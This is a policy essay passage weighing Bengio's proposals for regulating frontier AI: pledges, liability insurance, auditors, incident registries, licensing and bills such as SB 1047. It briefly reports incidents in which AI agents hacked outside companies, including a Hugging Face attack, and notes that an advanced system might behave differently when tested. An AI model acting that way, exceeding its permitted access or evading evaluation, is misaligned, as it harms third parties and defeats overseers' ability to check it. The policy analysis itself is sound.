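In mid-September, Bengio thought governments might be approaching a turning point on regulation, citing the recent incidents and the warnings from insiders, according to The News International. He was gloomier three weeks later, writing in his October letter that he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time, "even while the companies ask for it". The scientists' letter he joined a few days afterwards also asked companies to make AI security breaches public, Nichols reported.

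### The letter to safety staff

The letter of 8 October also contains Bengio's most direct criticism of the labs' leaders. Sam Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had often spoken about the risk, he wrote, "and yet have not done enough to address it". He accused the industry of giving safety research a lower priority and of pushing relentlessly towards AI that improves itself. He acknowledged that the chief executives face real constraints from shareholders and the profit motive, but wrote that they were not behaving like people who believed they had a choice.

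Bengio then asked researchers who put safety first to leave. His main argument is that safety work inside a lab does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of "making the next model easier to ship". He quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September. Coxon described colleagues so resigned to the race that they kept their heads down and tried to make their own piece of it safe.

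Others who left give similar accounts. Coxon said that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other than about safety. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety." These accounts deserve weight because they are first-hand and come from people who gave up good jobs. But people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of staff, because those who think they are achieving something tend to stay.

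The letter is also a recruitment appeal. Bengio wrote that LawZero, his non-profit, had a plan to secure billions of dollars more, but that it and similar organisations lacked time "and people like you". He was open about this interest, and it doesn't make his argument wrong. But he was asking readers to leave jobs where he concedes they have far more information and resources, and his case for leaving rests partly on a project whose results are still to come.

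The best reply to him comes from people whom OpenAI dismissed that same autumn. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight committees, describes the work they had done there. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. Outsiders could hardly have done either job. If everyone like them had left earlier, METR might have had a less helpful contact.

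Yet their dismissal also strengthens Bengio's case. Korbak and colleagues say they had worked within the norms of the time, and that the firings have left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI may see it differently. Either way, a lab's managers can stop insiders from improving its practice, just as they can drop a voluntary commitment.

Benton was about to start work at METR, a middle course between staying and joining a rival project. Such a move addresses Bengio's complaint about working for the labs while still allowing someone to examine their models, as long as the labs keep giving evaluators access.

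### What pledges are good for

The fullest general defence of voluntary commitments, Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, predates most of these events. He wrote it in February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris at which several companies published new frameworks. He argued that good rules are hard to write in advance and that a badly designed one can do lasting harm, citing American environmental reviews that now hold up clean-energy projects for years. If companies try out a practice first, lawmakers can see whether it works. Airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations before governments made them compulsory.

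AI has partly followed that path. The EU code that Bengio helped draft builds on the labs' own frameworks, which a stricter critic might have refused to use.

Pledges also give critics something to cite. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could accuse four companies of changing their standards only because the companies had set some. Public embarrassment may also have an effect. Five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, whereas early editions attracted little interest. Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that begins as a pledge can become the standard courts apply to every company.

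That legal benefit can also work in reverse. If most labs drop the promise to pause, a victim's lawyer will find it harder to argue that a reasonable lab would have paused. Wildeford described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma and noted that Google had just abandoned its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Aviation had decades to learn from its crashes, but he doubted that the slow route from pledge to law could keep up with AI.

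His defence therefore treats pledges as a stage on the way to law, as Bengio did when he responded to the Seoul commitments in 2024. They disagree mostly about how long that stage can safely last. Since then the labs have withdrawn or weakened their most burdensome commitments, while those that lawmakers had already written into law no longer depend on the labs' goodwill.

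## The binding rules he proposes

Bengio gave the UN Security Council a short list of demands in September 2026. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, later, to deploy. It would also have to report every security incident, hold a licence and carry liability insurance, as he said companies in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do.

Much of the list goes back to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by 25 researchers published in *Science* in 2024. The paper was more cautious about licensing, recommending that governments be ready to require it for exceptionally capable future systems, and it did not recommend insurance. It also proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed, so that lawmakers could pass them without first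 agreeing on how fast AI would advance.

### Liability and insurance

A lab that must pay for harm to outsiders has a financial reason to prevent it. The 2023 paper proposed that regulators hold developers responsible for harm they could reasonably foresee and prevent. This included harm that foreseeably follows from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict, so a lab could not avoid responsibility by saying it had not expected its model's behaviour.

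But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a lab's work has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, or an expected harm of $1 billion a year (these figures are illustrative, not Bengio's). A safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $500 million in expected harm a year, so society would gain from it even if it cost $300 million a year. But if the lab has only $100 billion in assets, its own expected loss is $100 million a year, and the measure would save it only $50 million, less than the measure costs.

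Insurance can change this, depending on how much of the harm it covers:

| | What the measure saves the lab each year | Does it pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | $50 million | No |
| Full $1 trillion cover, with a premium that matches the risk | $500 million | Yes |
| Cover capped at $20 billion, with a premium that matches the risk | $60 million | No |

With capped cover, the premium falls by only $10 million. The lab itself saves the other $50 million, since a disaster that size would still bankrupt it. The measure would pay for itself only if cover reached $500 billion.

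In November 2025 the Financial Times reported Bengio's proposal under the headline "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance". Bengio (2025) shared the article on Bluesky but called such insurance only "an option worth considering". By the time he addressed the Security Council, he wanted it to be compulsory.

Nuclear law makes it easier for victims to claim but limits how much they can get. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends adapting it to AI. Under his proposal, the developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, even if it had not been careless, up to a fixed limit and with compulsory insurance. In the United States, the operator of every licensed reactor must also contribute after an accident at any one of them, which gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. A similar rule would help in the example but not solve the problem,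 because if five labs of the same size shared liability, the measure would save them $250 million in total, still less than it costs.

The nuclear record suggests that insurers can price a rare disaster. By the 1970s they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. That proved roughly right, whereas the estimate in a government report was one in 20,000. Trout now works for an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in the idea.

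Insurers are moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites news that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. AIG was among the insurers that sought permission to limit such cover, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, far less than the $20 billion assumed in the example.

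CSIS also warns that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, which defeats the usual method of spreading risk across unrelated customers. If a government made insurance compulsory, it might find no one willing to sell it. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that if a lab has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger, but less so if insurers don't understand the product. Weil and CSIS both suggest that the government could share the largest losses. This would compensate victims, but it would shift risk that Bengio wants the labs to carry onto taxpayers.

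At realistic levels of cover, an insurer's inspections matter more than its premiums. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, and an AI insurer could refuse cover to a lab with poor security. But in the example, an insurer with $20 billion at stake saves only $10 million a year from the $300 million measure. An insurer that required the measure would probably lose the customer to a less demanding rival.

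Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in the most extreme risks than a paid auditor does, and he wants public oversight of those risks to continue. But he argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since it was a moderate accident caused by failures that could also lead to a much worse one.

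A single shared insurer would stop labs from shopping around. Trout recommends a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Dattani (2026) argues in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual could enforce standards and review incidents. A mutual run by the labs would be close to self-regulation, though its members would lose money when one of them was careless. Trout expects that without a mutual, the richest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would provide little independent scrutiny and leave smaller rivals with unaffordable premiums.

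Liability also depends on proving who caused the harm. Responsibility might be shared by a lab, a cloud company, a business that built an agent on the lab's model, and the person who used it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that under current law, American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without proof of carelessness. Carelessness is hard to prove while the industry has few settled standards of care.

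Under the nuclear model, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself disclosed what its agents had done. The link would be much harder to prove if a terrorist had used a chatbot as one source among many. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls to fill the gap. A separate EU directive, due to take effect in December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

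Some American opponents of regulation now present liability as a replacement for it. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but says liability is not a reason to leave them unregulated. The figures above support him, because a company that may go bankrupt has too little to lose from the worst outcomes.

### Auditors and who chooses them

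In October 2025 Bengio conceded that regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. He wanted the law to require developers to submit to independent auditors or insurers, which he said would make the companies' money "work for the public good" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*). An audit makes cutting corners easier to detect. The 2023 paper proposed that auditors work on site from the start of a model's development, with access to the model's inner workings and permission to retrain it for tests.

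Anthropic now allows something similar. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had given six staff of METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations may publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

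These evaluators appear fairly free to say what they find, which is a real improvement on a lab's own safety report. But the labs chose these arrangements and could presumably end them, whereas a bank cannot refuse an examiner. The agreements are therefore voluntary commitments, and if Bengio is right, they will be hardest to keep when a bad report would delay an important product. A law could fix this weakness without changing much of the evaluators' daily work.

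A legal requirement does not guarantee independence either. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private certifiers, who would audit them and report to federal overseers. Weil objects that under such schemes developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, so lenient certifiers would win more business. He compares the certifiers to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated.

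Supporters reply that the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence. But it would need its own experts to recognise leniency, and the scheme exists because the government has too few. If a public body assigned the auditor and collected the fee from the lab, that would remove the direct conflict of interest and require less technical skill. Bengio has said that auditors should be independent, but in his October 2025 remarks he did not specify who would appoint them.

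### Reporting accidents

Bengio wants companies to disclose what their systems can do, what data and resources they use, what risks they pose and how the companies manage those risks. He also wants a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Disclosure gives regulators, customers and insurers information they can use, though it doesn't by itself make an unsafe model more expensive.

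Cyber insurance illustrates the problem with leaving incidents unreported. According to LawAI, companies kept so many attacks secret that insurers struggled to learn how often they happened or how much damage they did. Most early policies covered only data breaches, because state laws had required companies to report those. CSIS calls a national database of AI incidents the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on.

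In October 2026, Bengio signed a scientists' letter proposing an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. The roughly 400 signatories, from 34 countries, said voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A month earlier, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed a White House accord on safety measures, but the accord had no formal means of enforcement.

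By then Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies. The letter said that models capable of hacking should run offline in the short term, and that without changes, future incidents would be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*).

LeCun did not sign. Reuters reported that he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not signs of a threat to human existence. That view is a reason to doubt Bengio's larger fears, but it hardly counts against containment standards, which exist to prevent engineering failures.

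A lab that searches thoroughly for incidents will have more to report, so it may look worse than one that doesn't. Liability further discourages disclosure, because an honest report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the victims of attacks because they feared creating evidence of negligence. Disclosure therefore has to be compulsory if liability is strict, and the rules may need to protect companies that report promptly. The letter proposed that incidents should "eventually" become public, which at least leaves time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it.

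### Permission to train and release

Licensing is the most demanding rule Bengio proposes. It would stop a lab from proceeding until it had made its case for safety, whereas liability makes a lab pay after an accident. He wants licensing partly because a lawsuit would be impossible after some of the accidents he fears. In April 2026 he called for an agency like the US drug regulator, and in October Hinton called for a similar approval system, according to Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

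Under the scheme described in the 2023 paper, a developer would submit a safety case that identified the dangers, explained the safeguards and made claims that others could test. Government would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts and auditors to check the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false. Bengio and his co-authors put the burden of proof on the company because they doubted that governments could quickly build enough expertise to evaluate AI reliably.

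Yet a regulator would still have to judge the proof. The paper acknowledges that current tests can sometimes reveal dangerous abilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", and that an advanced system might behave differently when tested. A regulator that applied the standard strictly might have to refuse every frontier model. If it accepted the best evidence available, a licence might mean little more than that the company had followed the usual procedure. Bengio would probably accept a refusal of every model, since he thinks nobody should build a system that could cause harm on a large scale, but someone less worried would see the licensing requirement as a disguised ban.

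His comparison with drugs and aircraft is partly helpful. Drug companies need permission to begin human trials, which resembles a licence to train a model. But a trial tests a fixed substance for a particular use, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and may gain abilities when someone adds new tools. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, reviewed practices from aviation and medicine after the Hugging Face attack. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that these practices "may not be enough" as agents become more capable (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*).

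The companies' older objections concern money. In October 2023 Insurance Journal reported that some of them feared high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2023 paper, called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said sandwich shops faced more rules than AI companies did. The comparison is a poor answer to the companies' objections, because food rules don't require a shop to prove that each new sandwich is safe before making it.

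Fixed costs also favour companies that are already large. To limit this problem, the paper proposes sparing small, predictable models and concentrating on the few most powerful ones. That protects universities and most start-ups, but not a new company trying to build frontier models, which would face much the same approval costs as Google with far less money. Bengio's scheme would probably reduce competition among frontier companies. He might count that as a benefit for safety, although he also warned the Security Council about the concentration of power.

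### SB 1047 and later bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI, would have made some of these rules law. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks, run basic safety tests and be able to shut down any model still under their control. The bill would also have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophes.

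In a Fortune op-ed that August, Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum" and wrote that its requirements closely matched what leading companies had already promised at the White House and in Seoul. He also wrote that "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework", although the bill he supported relied on self-assessment. The two positions are compatible if a court can punish a false or careless assessment, but this is much weaker than the proof to independent experts that he had asked for in 2023. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, helped arrange the op-ed.

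Bengio was replying to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had written in her own Fortune commentary that the bill would harm American AI. Critics argued that it would punish developers and discourage them from releasing models openly. Bengio answered that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside a developer's control, and that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. His answer addresses the shutdown duty, but a developer that might be liable for what strangers do with its model still has a strong reason not to publish it.

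Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. Licensing was much less likely to pass at the time, given that even a bill this close to the companies' own promises had failed. The veto also suggests that turning a pledge into law is more than a formality, because even if the wording is similar, a company can no longer drop the promise when it becomes expensive.

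California then passed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It protects whistleblowers and requires major developers to tell the government what safeguards they have, but Trout notes that it does not assign liability as clearly as the earlier bill did. It therefore includes some of the disclosure requirements Bengio proposes, but little else on his list.

In November 2025 Bengio suggested that countries and companies could look to the EU AI Act as a model (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*). The Act's enforcement powers go further than those in California's law, but it does not require a licence before training.

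Three proposals in the US Congress, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), resemble different parts of his list. The revised FRONTIER Act includes no binding federal safety standards, and Weil says it would need an amendment to link its audits to insurance. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to Bengio's licence to deploy. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December 2026.
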